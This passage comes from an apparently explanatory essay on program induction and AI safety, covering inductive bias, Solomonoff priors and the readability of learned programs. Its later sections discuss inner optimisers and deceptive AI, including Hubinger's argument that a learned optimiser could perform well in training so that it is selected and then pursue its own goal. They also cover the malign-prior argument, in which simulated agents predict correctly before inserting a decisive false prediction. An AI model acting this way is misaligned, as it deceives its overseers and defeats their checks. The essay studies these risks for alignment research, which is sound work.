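The names p and p1 mean nothing by themselves, but a reader can work out that p1 is "parent" and p is "grandparent" because their definitions are ultimately built from familiar words. A program whose definitions are all built this way is easier to decipher than Wentworth's diagram with every label removed. If the definitions are built from the brightness of individual pixels, the reader faces much the same problem as when interpreting a neuron.

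### Ruthenis's standalone world models

Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, wants to make this kind of traceable structure the goal of learning. *Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025) proposes a method that takes in data and outputs a model of the world in a symbolic language, with no agent attached. Reading the result would be difficult, like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook at the same time, but people know how to do both.

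Ruthenis starts from the fact that people can hold only a few things in mind at once and yet understand economies and living bodies. They divide a complicated thing into parts, understand each part, and then treat that part as a single unit. Ruthenis infers that the world allows descriptions in which every step is simple for someone who has understood the steps before it.

Compression is supposed to find such a description. If a data set describes 1,000 bicycles, defining a bicycle once and listing how each one differs takes less space than describing all of them in full. A good enough compressor would do this at every level, so that each piece of information appeared in only one place. Ruthenis argues that the shortest description would therefore also be well organised.

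To keep the description readable, Ruthenis would measure its length in a language people already know, such as Python. The learner might do better with its own concepts and notation, but it would have to define them in Python first, and the definitions would count towards the length. A neural network would need a very long definition because every weight would have to be written out. Ruthenis therefore expects the learner to build its new language through a chain of simple definitions. A reader who met an unfamiliar term could trace it back to ordinary Python and then work forward again.

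Ruthenis does not propose to find this description by searching through programs, and accepts that symbolic search is a poor way to learn. The learning process may take any form, as long as its output is symbolic. The work falls into three parts:

- **Learning abstractions:** finding the function that leads from low-level data to a higher-level concept, such as from cells to the person they make up. Ruthenis considers the theory for this well developed.
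- **Recognising them again:** noticing a known concept when it appears in different data. In the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, a pattern called a glider moves from cell to cell, so no fixed set of cells represents it. Ruthenis has an informal understanding of this problem but has not yet formalised it.
- **Assembling data:** dividing raw data into sets of examples that share the same structure. This is circular, because the learner needs examples to learn an abstraction, and needs abstractions to recognise which examples belong together. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* (2025), Ruthenis admits to having done little work on it.

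Ruthenis has a good answer to Legg's theorem. Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people use it easily because they can go straight to the article they need, and a complex model could be equally navigable. This does not show that compression would produce a navigable model, and there is reason to doubt it, since minimising length does not favour steps that are simple for a human reader. Ruthenis expects some needlessly cryptic code and hopes that practical adjustments will deal with it. The claim that a network would be too long to encode is also questionable for knowledge that consists of countless weak tendencies, such as which words tend to occur together, because a large table of numbers may well be the shortest way to store them.

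Another problem is the computation needed to find a model. Ruthenis argues that translating a model into a readable language adds only a fixed amount of computation, but this argument doesn't show how to find the model in the first place. In a comment on the agenda, Wyeth says that it seems to require a revolution in program induction, or even a complete solution to it. Ruthenis replies that a new line of theory can make an old problem easier, as the car did for people who wanted faster horses. Wyeth answers that researchers in program induction have long used neural guidance and hierarchical concepts, and asks what Ruthenis has that they lack. Ruthenis promises to answer in private. Until there is a working algorithm, Wyeth's scepticism seems justified.

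### Experiments with readers

Researchers have tested whether people understand learned programs, though only very small ones. The tests build on a distinction that the AI pioneer Donald Michie drew in 1988. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains it, a weak learner improves its predictions with more data, and a strong learner also states what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would by studying the data alone. By this standard, readability has to be measured, because writing a program in logic doesn't guarantee it.

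Muggleton and colleagues define a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly and then putting it away. In one experiment, they found that both meaningless names and the program's complexity affected comprehension. In another, participants could not work out a relation from examples, but could apply it correctly after seeing the definition found by Metagol, a learning system. This is evidence that people can learn something from a learned program that they would otherwise have missed.

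A later study, *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020), found that learned rules can also do harm. The researchers taught people the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns to claim territories, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Half of the participants studied positions with explanations based on these rules, in words and pictures, and the other half saw only the correct moves. The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all of whom had middling scores before the training.

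| Positions | Learned rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the move that wins | No clear effect |
| Win in two moves | Create two threats and leave the opponent with none | Better scores than without it (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Seven linked conditions and moves | Scores fell after the training (p = 0.005) |

Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the explanations had no effect. Ai and colleagues propose that a rule helps only inside a "cognitive window", meaning that it is short enough to learn and takes less mental effort to apply than solving the problem unaided. The rule for winning in one move doesn't save effort, and the rule for winning in three moves is too long to learn. They estimate the limit on length at about two clauses for the online group and four for a group of students, based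 on participants' written descriptions of their strategies. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) restates the idea in terms of working memory: an explanation does harm when learning it requires searching through more possibilities than a person can keep in mind.

This evidence is weak. The student group had only 13 members and showed no significant effect, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect either. The exact limits of two and four clauses are unreliable, but a correct rule can confuse people even when it is only a little longer than one that helps them.

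*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could make learned programs easier to understand by explaining them in plain English. A logic-based system learned programs for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. The best strategy is to choose the test that splits the possible locations of the fault most evenly, so that either result rules out about half of them. Language models then explained the programs. Other language models rated these explanations above hand-made templates, but people who read the explanations did no better than people who learned on their own. Short explanations by experts did help participants who had started with higher scores. Some of the highly rated explanations also contained a critical error, which the researchers found only by checking them by hand. High ratings from a language model therefore don't guarantee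 that an explanation is correct or helps people learn, though the models date from early 2025 and newer ones may explain better.

Participants in all these studies had to remember what they had read, whereas a safety reviewer can keep the program open, run it and take notes. In other respects, the reviewer's task is much harder. The programs in these studies were tiny and correct, but a reviewer would have to search a program of perhaps millions of lines for a flaw that might not exist. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* stated in 2018 that no system could learn deeply structured logical theories for realistic problems, so nobody could test whether people would understand them. Experiments on reading learned programs still use toy problems.

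### The alternative of reading networks

Meanwhile, neural networks have become better understood. In 2023, 1a3orn listed neurons that responded to Pokémon or to Catholicism, an edit that made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and a maze-solving agent that researchers redirected by changing a single pattern of internal activity. Anthropic later extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and amplified one of them to produce "Golden Gate Claude", which kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. 1a3orn regards this kind of control as the best proof of understanding.

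These methods have not made networks as readable as code. As of 2026, researchers can find many meaningful features in a large model and alter its behaviour by changing them, but they cannot fully explain how any leading model reaches its answers. Methods such as MIPS, which turn a whole network into code, still work only on very small networks. By 2025, Wyeth saw a trend among researchers towards pragmatism, or even pessimism, about ever fully understanding networks.

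Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a system behaves differently after a certain date. In an explicit program, a search tool can list every line that reads the clock, and the reviewer can check what each one does. In a network, the reviewer would have to look for features that represent dates and test what happens when they change, and finding nothing suspicious would prove little. The program loses much of this advantage if its input reveals the date indirectly, as news stories might. The date could then enter through any part of the program that handles text, and those parts are the most likely to consist of learned numbers.

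## Who chooses the inductive bias

Many programs can fit the same data, and a learner's inductive bias decides which one the search picks. Reviewers can read the program only after it has been picked, but the designer of an explicit learner can influence the choice beforehand by setting the bias. Advocates count this as a safety gain because other people can inspect and dispute a bias that is written down. But a chosen bias may still be a bad one, and the bias of deep learning may be less mysterious than advocates assume.

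### Seven levers

An explicit learner gives its designer at least seven ways to influence which program wins.

| Lever | What the designer sets | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Primitives | The commands in the language | An idea with its own command is short to write, so it gets more prior weight |
| Length penalty | The cost of each extra symbol | A heavy penalty favours a short rule with a few errors over a long, exact one |
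| Time penalty | The cost of extra computing steps | A slow program can lose to a longer but faster one |
| Types | Which inputs each command accepts | The search skips programs that, for example, add a number to a word |
| Templates | The permitted shapes of a rule | The learner may consider only rules that link two relations, as "grandparent" links "parent" with itself |
| Background rules | Facts and requirements that the program must respect | Programs that contradict them drop out |
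| Search order | Which candidates come first | If the search stops at the first program that fits, the order decides which one that is |

Of these, background rules affect safety most directly. If engineers can state in logic that two valves must never be open together, an inductive logic programming system can treat that as a requirement and reject any rule that conflicts with it. But systems that tolerate noisy data may treat the requirement as a preference. Also, nobody knows how to write most human values in logic.

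Deep learning has rough counterparts to some of these controls. The layout of the network limits what it can easily express. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, both discourage some solutions. Gradient descent is the search method. But the designer can't predict the effects of these choices as well. A 50-symbol limit excludes exactly the programs longer than 50 symbols, while nobody can list the functions that a given amount of dropout makes less likely.

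### The same examples in two languages

Suppose a learner sees three lists of numbers, each with the right answer: (3) gives 3, (5, 2) gives 5, and (9, 4, 1) gives 9. It must then give the answer for (2, 7). The rule could be "take the first number" or "take the largest number".

Two designers each wrote a language with 16 equally likely commands, so each command takes four bits to encode. Language A has a command for the first item of a list but none for the largest, so the learner has to find the largest by going through the list and keeping the larger number at each step. Language B has a command for the largest item, and the learner gets the first item by looking up item number 1.

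| Rule | Answer for (2, 7) | Length in A | Length in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 2 | 8 bits | 12 bits |
| Largest number | 7 | 16 bits | 8 bits |

If these are the only two candidates, the learner that uses language A assigns a probability of 99.6% to 2, and the learner that uses language B assigns 94% to 7. These conflicting predictions follow from each designer's decision about which commands would be useful, which didn't require an opinion about lists like (2, 7).

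If the data are reliable, one more example, (2, 7), would be enough to rule out one of the rules. If one answer in ten is wrong, each such example shifts the odds by a factor of about nine, and the learner with language A would need three of them to overcome initial odds of 256 to 1 against the correct rule. Only examples where the rules disagree help, so even a million lists that begin with their largest number would not change the odds.

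A designer who suspects that the answer is "largest" can add that command to language A. This shortens the solution from 16 bits to 8 and gives it about 256 times as much weight before the learner has seen any data. Templates and background rules can supply even more of the solution, until the designer has more or less coded the answer by hand and the learner only fills in a detail. Inductive logic programming's rediscovery of quicksort came close to this, since the learner already had the command for splitting a list.

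Heavy customisation takes expert time, and it can exclude the right program if the expert is mistaken. The resulting system may also fail when the task changes. Designers therefore have the most control over the bias in areas that people already understand well, where they least need a learner. DreamCoder avoids some of this work by adding its own primitives, but the training tasks then determine part of the bias.

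### The search for a neutral language

A language that favoured no answer without good reason would help, but a simple count shows that a learner can't just treat all possibilities alike. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return a whole number in the same range. About 288 quintillion of these functions satisfy f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and exactly one nineteenth of those give each possible value of f(0). A learner that weighted them all equally would have learned nothing about f(0) from the three known values.

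Most people would guess that f(x) = x, so f(0) = 0. But the function

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with the result reduced to its remainder after division by 19,

also fits, and gives f(0) = 9. Nor can past experience alone justify the usual guess. A learner that has seen many earlier functions faces the same count one level up, because equally many ways of continuing the series lead to each possible next function.

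Solomonoff induction seems to offer a way out because it includes every program. But a program's length depends on the universal machine that runs it, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this machine is the one free parameter in the definition. The standard defence is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

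|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where K_U(x) and K_V(x) are the Kolmogorov complexities of x on the two machines. The proof is short. Machine U can run any program written for V if it first loads an interpreter, which is a program that translates V's commands. The shortest program on U is therefore at most as long as the shortest one on V plus the interpreter, and the same holds in reverse. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter.

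According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists usually treat the choice of machine as mostly unimportant and prove only theorems that hold for all universal machines. This is reasonable for long sequences. If the interpreter between two machines takes 10,000 bits (about 1,250 characters of text), the machines differ by at most 0.01 bits per symbol on a million-bit sequence.

Sterkenburg replies that it matters which choice comes first. If someone fixes two machines and then collects more data, the difference per symbol shrinks toward zero. But if the data come first, whoever picks the machines can make the difference as large as they like. A designer with a limited set of examples and a free choice of language is in this second position. Neth (2022) gives a simple case in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. After ten zeros, a predictor based on an ordinary programming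 language predicts another zero, because a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that switches to ones after the tenth. A predictor based on a "gruesome" machine, whose basic commands make the switching program shorter, predicts a one.

The constant also has a large effect on the weights. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that changing the machine can multiply a hypothesis's prior weight by up to 4^c. One factor of 2^c comes from the change in the hypothesis's length, and the other from rescaling the weights to add up to 1. For a ten-bit interpreter, 4^c is about a million. For a sequence that follows a fixed rule, the standard bound on Solomonoff induction's mistakes is about 1.4 mistakes per bit of the rule's program. An interpreter of 10,000 bits could therefore raise the bound by about 14,000 mistakes, and the bound does not limit how much harm each one does.

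### Replies to the problem

One reply is that different starting points stop mattering as evidence accumulates. A theorem from 1962 implies that the predictions of all Solomonoff priors, whatever their machines, almost surely converge when given the same data. Neth accepts this for the ideal version but shows that it can fail for computable versions. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and different predictors miss different sequences. For example, a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin flip gives an endless run of zeros a probability of zero, while another may give it a probability of one. Even after a billion zeros, the first predictor will still put the chance of another zero at 50%, while the second will put it at 100%.

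Advocates can thus appeal to eventual agreement or to computable approximations, but not to both. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and time limit. The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction therefore rules out very little.

Another idea is to learn the universal machine from data. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) puts a prior on all universal machines and updates it on a set of training sequences. As the training set grows, the average excess error falls to zero. But Young also proves that the priors one can build this way are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff priors. The designer still has to choose an inductive bias, now by setting each machine's initial weight instead of picking a single machine.

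Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring a program's length relative to all the information the learner already has, which they call its vantage point, instead of seeking an absolute measure of simplicity. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, for example, but someone who has memorised the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet" to identify it. They prove that another predictor can do better than Solomonoff induction from this vantage point only to the extent that the predictor's code already contains information about the data.

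This seems the best of the replies as an account of good prediction. It explains why the gruesome machine is a poor choice for us, since nothing we know makes its odd commands easy to reach. The reply's drawback as a safety measure is that nobody could review the bias, whereas people can argue about a list of 16 commands. Its example of a vantage point is an AI program with a command line, storage devices and a network connection, and the bias would depend on everything such a system can look up.

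A more modest defence treats simplicity as a practical tool. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) agree that simplicity depends on the language and say it should, because how easily a learner can learn something also depends on the language. When designers know little about the right answer, they can start with the shortest hypotheses and raise the length limit until one fits. This keeps the number of candidates manageable at each stage. It does not make the short hypothesis more likely to be true, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl's remark that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

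The choice of language matters more for an agent than for a predictor. New data eventually correct a predictor's mistakes, but an agent's actions affect which data it sees. If its prior makes it nearly certain that leaving a room is disastrous, it will stay inside and never find out otherwise. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has no counterpart of the invariance theorem. With a badly chosen universal machine, it can keep its initial bias forever and perform almost as badly as possible. So a designer who wants a safe agent can't pick just any reasonable-looking language and rely on experience to correct the agent's bias.

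### What training favours

The comparison with deep learning depends on how much people know about the inductive bias of neural networks. Zach Furman argues in *Deep learning as program synthesis* that training a network is a workable form of program search that tends to find simple procedures made of reusable parts. If he is right, deep learning already has roughly the bias that advocates of program induction would choose.

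Furman's clearest example is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which totals start again from 0 after 112, like hours on a clock. It trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did no better than chance on the rest, which suggests it had memorised the answers. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps.

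Researchers who examined the weights found that the network had switched to a method based on trigonometry. To add 100 and 50, it works roughly as follows:

1. It represents each number as a position on a circle, with 113 equal steps to a full turn. This puts 100 at 318.6° and 50 at 159.3°.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles, using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, to find the position of the sum. The angles add up to 477.9°, which is the same position as 117.9°.
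3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The number 37 also sits at 117.9°, so it gets the top score of 1, and 37 is the right answer.

On this circle, 38 scores 0.998, which is almost as high. The network therefore does the same calculation on several circles at once, each with a different step size. The right answer scores 1 on all of them, while the scores of wrong answers tend to cancel out.

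The memorised answers and the trigonometric method both fit the training pairs, so something other than the data, in this case weight decay, must have determined which one the network ended up using. A designer could have set the weight decay without knowing that it would produce trigonometry. Furman warns that it is unclear how far this explanation applies to other networks.

Furman also cites an experiment in which a network generalised well when trained on correctly labelled photographs, but could also memorise the same photographs with random labels. It could have memorised the correctly labelled photographs too, but it found a general rule instead, as one would expect from a learner that favours simple solutions.

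Furman presents all this as a hypothesis with two large gaps. Nobody has defined what counts as a program inside a network, where the weights can change smoothly from one method to another with no clear boundary. Nor has anyone explained how gradient descent finds simple programs so quickly, when known approximations to Solomonoff induction take exponential time.

There is also evidence that networks don't simply favour short programs. A pseudorandom generator is a short program whose output looks random. As Furman points out in the discussion below the essay, ordinary training can't learn such a generator from its output in a reasonable time, because anything that could would break widely used cryptography. A commenter describes a network that had to answer several easy questions about images and report whether the number of "yes" answers was odd. Training failed at about four questions,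 but worked with 20 when the network was also trained on the separate answers. Gradient descent seems to favour programs it can reach in small, useful steps, which need not be the shortest.

### Measuring the preference for simplicity

The study of randomly weighted networks mentioned at the start, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), put numbers on the preference. The researchers recorded which yes-or-no function each network computed, and found that the probability of a function f was roughly proportional to

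2^(−C(f)),

where C(f) estimates the length of f's description using Lempel-Ziv, a standard method for compressing files. The result hardly changed when the researchers drew the random weights in a different way.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out that this preference is weaker than a rule that always picks the simplest function. A particular function with a 30-bit description is about a thousand times less likely than one with a 20-bit description, but about a thousand times as many functions have 30-bit descriptions. The two groups start out with similar total probability, so the data can determine which group is favored.

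Sterkenburg finds the measurement interesting but doubts that it has much bearing on Solomonoff induction, because Lempel-Ziv is only one of many ways to compress data. The practical question is which kinds of data suit this bias. The same question applies to a language that a person designs. Researchers know the general character of a network's bias fairly well, at least for small networks, but they can't predict which of two plausible rules a large one will learn. With an explicit learner, someone who thinks of both rules can work out the odds in advance, as in the example of the two languages.

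### When the simpler answer is the wrong one

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that a preference for simplicity, which advocates of program induction usually treat as a good thing, could make AI systems less safe. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a crude rule that agrees with them in most situations may be much simpler than an accurate one. A learner might settle on the crude rule even if the training data, taken as a whole, favour the accurate one.

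They support this with a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks. Suppose a network can settle on a simple solution or an accurate one. Let a be the extra average loss of the simple solution on each training example, and let d be the amount by which it is less complex, on a scale that measures how precisely the weights must be set. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is approximately

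d · ln n − a · n.

The simple solution stays ahead as long as n / ln n is less than d / a. With invented values of d = 10 and a = 0.001, the accurate solution overtakes it after about 117,000 examples. If the two solutions differ only in rare situations, so that the average difference in loss is a thousand times smaller, the accurate solution needs about 190 million examples to overtake it. Those rare situations may include the ones that matter most for safety, such as an emergency or an instruction to hide a crime.

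The formula describes Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They cite one experiment in which transformers behaved similarly, moving first towards a simpler solution and later to a more complex and accurate one. But the simpler solution generalised, while the later one had memorised the training tasks. A preference for simplicity can evidently help or harm, depending on what the simple solution is.

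Explicit learners face the same problem. Suppose a learner that uses minimum description length has to infer how an assistant should behave from recorded decisions. The rule "do what the user asks" takes 100 bits, and a version with an exception for requests that endanger other people takes 400. Each recorded refusal of a dangerous request takes 10 extra bits to encode under the short rule, so the learner selects the longer rule only if the records contain more than 30 such refusals. With 20, it would treat the refusals as noise and drop the exception, as the criterion its designer chose requires.

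A bias can therefore be deliberately chosen and still be unsafe. But choosing it lets the designer do this calculation before anyone uses the system, and then add more examples, reduce the length penalty or supply the exception as a background rule. With a network, people would probably have to find the missing exception by testing. The designer still has to think of the exception first, and define "endanger" well enough for a program to use it.

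The advantage also shrinks in hybrid systems, where the language model that writes the candidate programs supplies much of the prior. If the model never writes the version with the exception, the system can't select it, even if the data include a thousand recorded refusals.

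## What explicit programs settle about goals

A learner that prefers short programs may drop an exception that matters. Some alignment researchers worry about a worse outcome, in which the program it selects pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Such a program would be an inner optimiser, a learned hypothesis or model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the training goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call this mesa-optimisation and ask when a learned model will be an optimiser and what its objective will be. They focus mainly on neural networks, but the worry applies at least as directly to a search for short programs. Wyeth suspects that even the simplest algorithms for intelligence would have this problem.

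### Why a short program might plan

Suppose a learner has to predict the routes that drivers take through a town with 1,000 junctions, each with four streets. A table of the next turn for every starting point and destination has 999,000 entries and, at two bits each, takes about 2 million bits. A map that lists the two ends and the length of all 2,000 streets takes about 60,000 bits. A program that searches the map for the shortest route might add 2,000 more. A learner that uses minimum description length will choose the map and the search program, which together are about a thirtieth as long as the table.

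This program is an inner optimiser, though a harmless one, and its goal is to minimise distance. If the drivers wanted to save time, and the records came from quiet days when the shortest route was also the quickest, then the learner has picked a goal the drivers never had. In a program this small, a reviewer can find the line that adds up distances and change it to add up minutes.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argues that many short programs are powerful optimisers with simple goals, and that the shortest program for a hard enough task is probably one of them. Such an optimiser could be dangerous, because most simple goals are not what people want. If it understood its situation, it might perform well in training so that it would be selected, then pursue its own goal later. Hubinger calls such a system deceptive. Good training results would not distinguish it from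 a system with the intended goal. However, Hubinger warns that the argument does not carry over straightforwardly to real machine-learning systems.

The risk of inner optimisers depends on the language in which the learner writes its hypotheses. Context tree weighting rules them out because every hypothesis is a table of counts, which cannot plan. A general-purpose language can express any planner, but the programs that pure search finds today are tiny, which leaves little room for a model of the people running the search. In a hybrid system, the language model that writes the code might be an inner optimiser even if the code is not.

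### The malign-prior argument

The most detailed version of the worry concerns Solomonoff induction. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed it in 2016, and Mark Xu set it out more fully in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). "Malign" here means that agents with their own aims would control some of the predictions. The argument goes as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate whole worlds. Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, so it gives these programs substantial weight. The rules of the Game of Life fit into 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Mark Xu guesses that 8 more bytes could specify a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 more could say which cell to read as output. Allowing for error, the total might be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 bytes.
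2. In some of these worlds, intelligent beings evolve and come to control much of what happens.
3. The beings discover that their world has simple laws and therefore has weight in the prior. They take control of the places that a short program would be most likely to read as output.
4. They work out where people use the prior to make important decisions, simulate those situations, and output what the user is about to observe.
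5. After a long run of correct predictions, they output a false one that will influence the user in their favour.

The shortest way to predict some data may be to run a world whose inhabitants have their own aims. Mark Xu compares this to an awkward version of Python in which programmers have to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python has a command that runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost anything is to put ordinary Python in quotes and run that. Any safety feature of the awkward version would then be useless.

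How much weight these agents get depends on the length of their program compared with the intended one. Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) quotes a calculation by Wei Dai for the case where both worlds have the same laws. The intended hypothesis has length

K(laws) + K(our starting conditions | laws) + K(our location),

and the agents' hypothesis has length

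K(laws) + K(their starting conditions | laws) + K(location of their simulation),

where K(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b. The program doesn't have to describe the agents or their technology, because these arise as the simulated world runs. If the agents' hypothesis were ten bits shorter, it would get 1,024 times as much weight as the intended one. No amount of past data would change this ratio, because both hypotheses predicted all of it.

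The agents' hypothesis might be shorter because the intended hypothesis has to specify our location, down to one sensor in an enormous universe, and that takes many bits. The agents can find the interesting places by reasoning, which adds nothing to the length of the program. Mark Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours these agents, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. By ignoring everything else, the agents could gain a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits.

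### Objections and replies

A program that predicts correctly and then cheats need not be longer than one that goes on predicting correctly. The cheating would add length if someone had to write it into the program, but it is a decision that the program's inhabitants make. The program itself contains only the laws, the starting conditions and the rule for reading the output.

Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't rule out the problem either. It limits only the total error, and one false prediction at a decisive moment fits easily within that limit. It does mean the agents can't cheat often, because a hypothesis loses nearly all its weight when it confidently predicts something that doesn't happen.

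Michael Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021) disputes the assumption that the agents could control their output. In Cohen's model, they live inside a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer, and cannot observe the instructions that decide what it outputs. A machine with ten internal states might have 80 such instructions with three options each, giving 3^80 possible rules. Guessing the whole rule would require about 127 bits, far more than the agents gain by concentrating on important decisions.

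Christiano replies in the same exchange that the intended hypothesis faces a similar penalty, because very few output rules read the data from one particular camera on Earth. He adds that the agents could influence many possible outputs at once, for instance by creating the highest-energy events in their universe or building a quadrillion cameras. Cohen answers that effort does not help agents who have no information about the output, and that sensible agents would not put much effort into such a gamble. If each step requires them to act oddly, it might take fewer bits to write the trick directly into a program that contains no agents. The dispute is about which programs are shorter, and nobody can write those programs to compare them.

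Critics also point out that simulating other worlds would use computing power that the agents could spend on things they value. Defenders reply that one investigation would serve many targets, and that some worlds would have far more computing power than others. According to Christiano, a civilisation could also make the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which would penalise its hypothesis by only 7 bits.

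Agents with opposite aims might cancel each other out. Mark Xu answers that the simplest suitable world could have most of the influence over a given decision, or that a hundred equally influential groups could each act with 1% probability. Another defence is to choose the universal machine using historical details that would be hard to simulate, so that no group knows which version of the prior to influence. This would fail if some group could simulate the history anyway, or if the groups could cooperate.

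*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, raises a more basic difficulty. Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, so agents inside a computable world can't use it or exactly simulate anyone who does. People can't use it either, so the malign prior argument matters in practice only if it applies to approximations.

### Limits on computing time

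A speed prior gives slow programs less weight, so it penalizes programs that simulate a world. If the penalty is one bit for each doubling of the running time, a simulation of 10^50 steps loses 166 bits compared with a program that takes one step. A reviewer of Mark Xu's essay doubts that this is enough. The reviewer argues that a learner is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason about who might be simulating it. Such a learner could reach a conclusion about simulators by approximate reasoning, without running their world step by step. David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) also holds that the argument does not depend on Solomonoff induction.

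In the discussion below Wyeth's essay, one commenter suggests considering only programs up to a fixed length and running time. The usual limit on errors would still hold relative to any predictor within those bounds. Another replies that simulating our universe takes far too much computation to fit within them, so the search would have to find an efficient shortcut, possibly a better learning algorithm with goals of its own. The first commenter thinks this unlikely, because a general learner that runs a particular predictor is almost never the shortest way to write that predictor. This disagreement matters more for practical program induction than the ones about simulated worlds, because every practical system limits running time.

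Wyeth's essay is the most recent entry in *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate on the forum LessWrong. Wyeth used to reject the argument and now accepts part of it. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its observations belong to a computer making predictions, so it gives a low probability to their coming from a robot's sensors and not, say, from the inside of a star. Simulators who care only about decision-makers would explain why the observations come from a robot's sensors. But the simulators' world would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, contain enormous computing power and have inhabitants who care about other universes. The hypothesis that they produce the observations would also lose weight each time a decisive moment passed without interference. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". This seems right for today's program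 learners, but the argument undermines the idea that an explicit preference for short programs is enough to make a learner safe.

### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked a related question about whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can contain an agent with its own aims, and suspected that it cannot. If an agent inside the circuit has to work out whether to predict well, replacing that reasoning with a fixed "yes" would make the circuit smaller. This is hard to prove because the agent's reasoning might be scrambled as thoroughly as an encrypted message, in which case no efficient procedure could find the part to replace.

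Hubinger's 2019 essay gives an argument for the opposite answer, based on two assumptions. The first is that the smallest circuit that does well on average across some collection of tasks is a learner, which searches for a good policy for each task and then follows it. The second is that it finds a deceptive policy for one of these tasks. The collection can be turned into one large task that begins by picking one of the tasks at random. A circuit does well on the large task exactly when it does well on the collection on average, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. The smallest circuit for the large task will therefore sometimes follow a deceptive policy.

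As a commenter points out, the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any other property, so its conclusion depends entirely on the two suppositions. Hubinger defends the first by noting that a table of answers grows with the number of tasks, while a learning algorithm doesn't have to. Another commenter expects the fastest program to have good methods built in, since people resort to learning when they don't know those methods. Hubinger counters with the task of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to see how a program could avoid searching. This example makes the first supposition plausible for some tasks, but it gives no reason to expect that the search would find something deceptive.

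*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* identifies "forwarding" as the central problem. A designer can reward the outer program for speed, but if that program is itself a learner, it may look for simple policies instead of fast ones. The review also discusses a proposal to penalise a program's average running time instead of its maximum, because penalising only the maximum would leave a program that needs a lot of time for hard inputs with spare time on easy ones, which it could use to scheme. The review acknowledges that many of the arguments in this area lack formal proofs. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues more optimistically that a well-tuned penalty on running time could largely prevent malign hypotheses from winning.

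Explicit circuits also allow a more direct check. *Training trace priors and speed priors* proposes a penalty for every gate whose output never changes during training. In the simplest case, a plan to misbehave later would contain a gate that outputs "not yet" on every training example, so it would be penalized. Programmers similarly look for lines of code that no test has run. But the penalty would also apply to a legitimate emergency rule that stayed inactive in training, and it could miss a plan if the circuit spread the decision over several gates that each change for other reasons.

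### Goals given on purpose

Even if no unwanted goal appears, the designer still has to give an agent the right one. One hope for explicit systems is that prediction and values can sit in separate modules. A planner would give each possible action a the score

Σ P(h | data) × V(h, a), summed over all hypotheses h,

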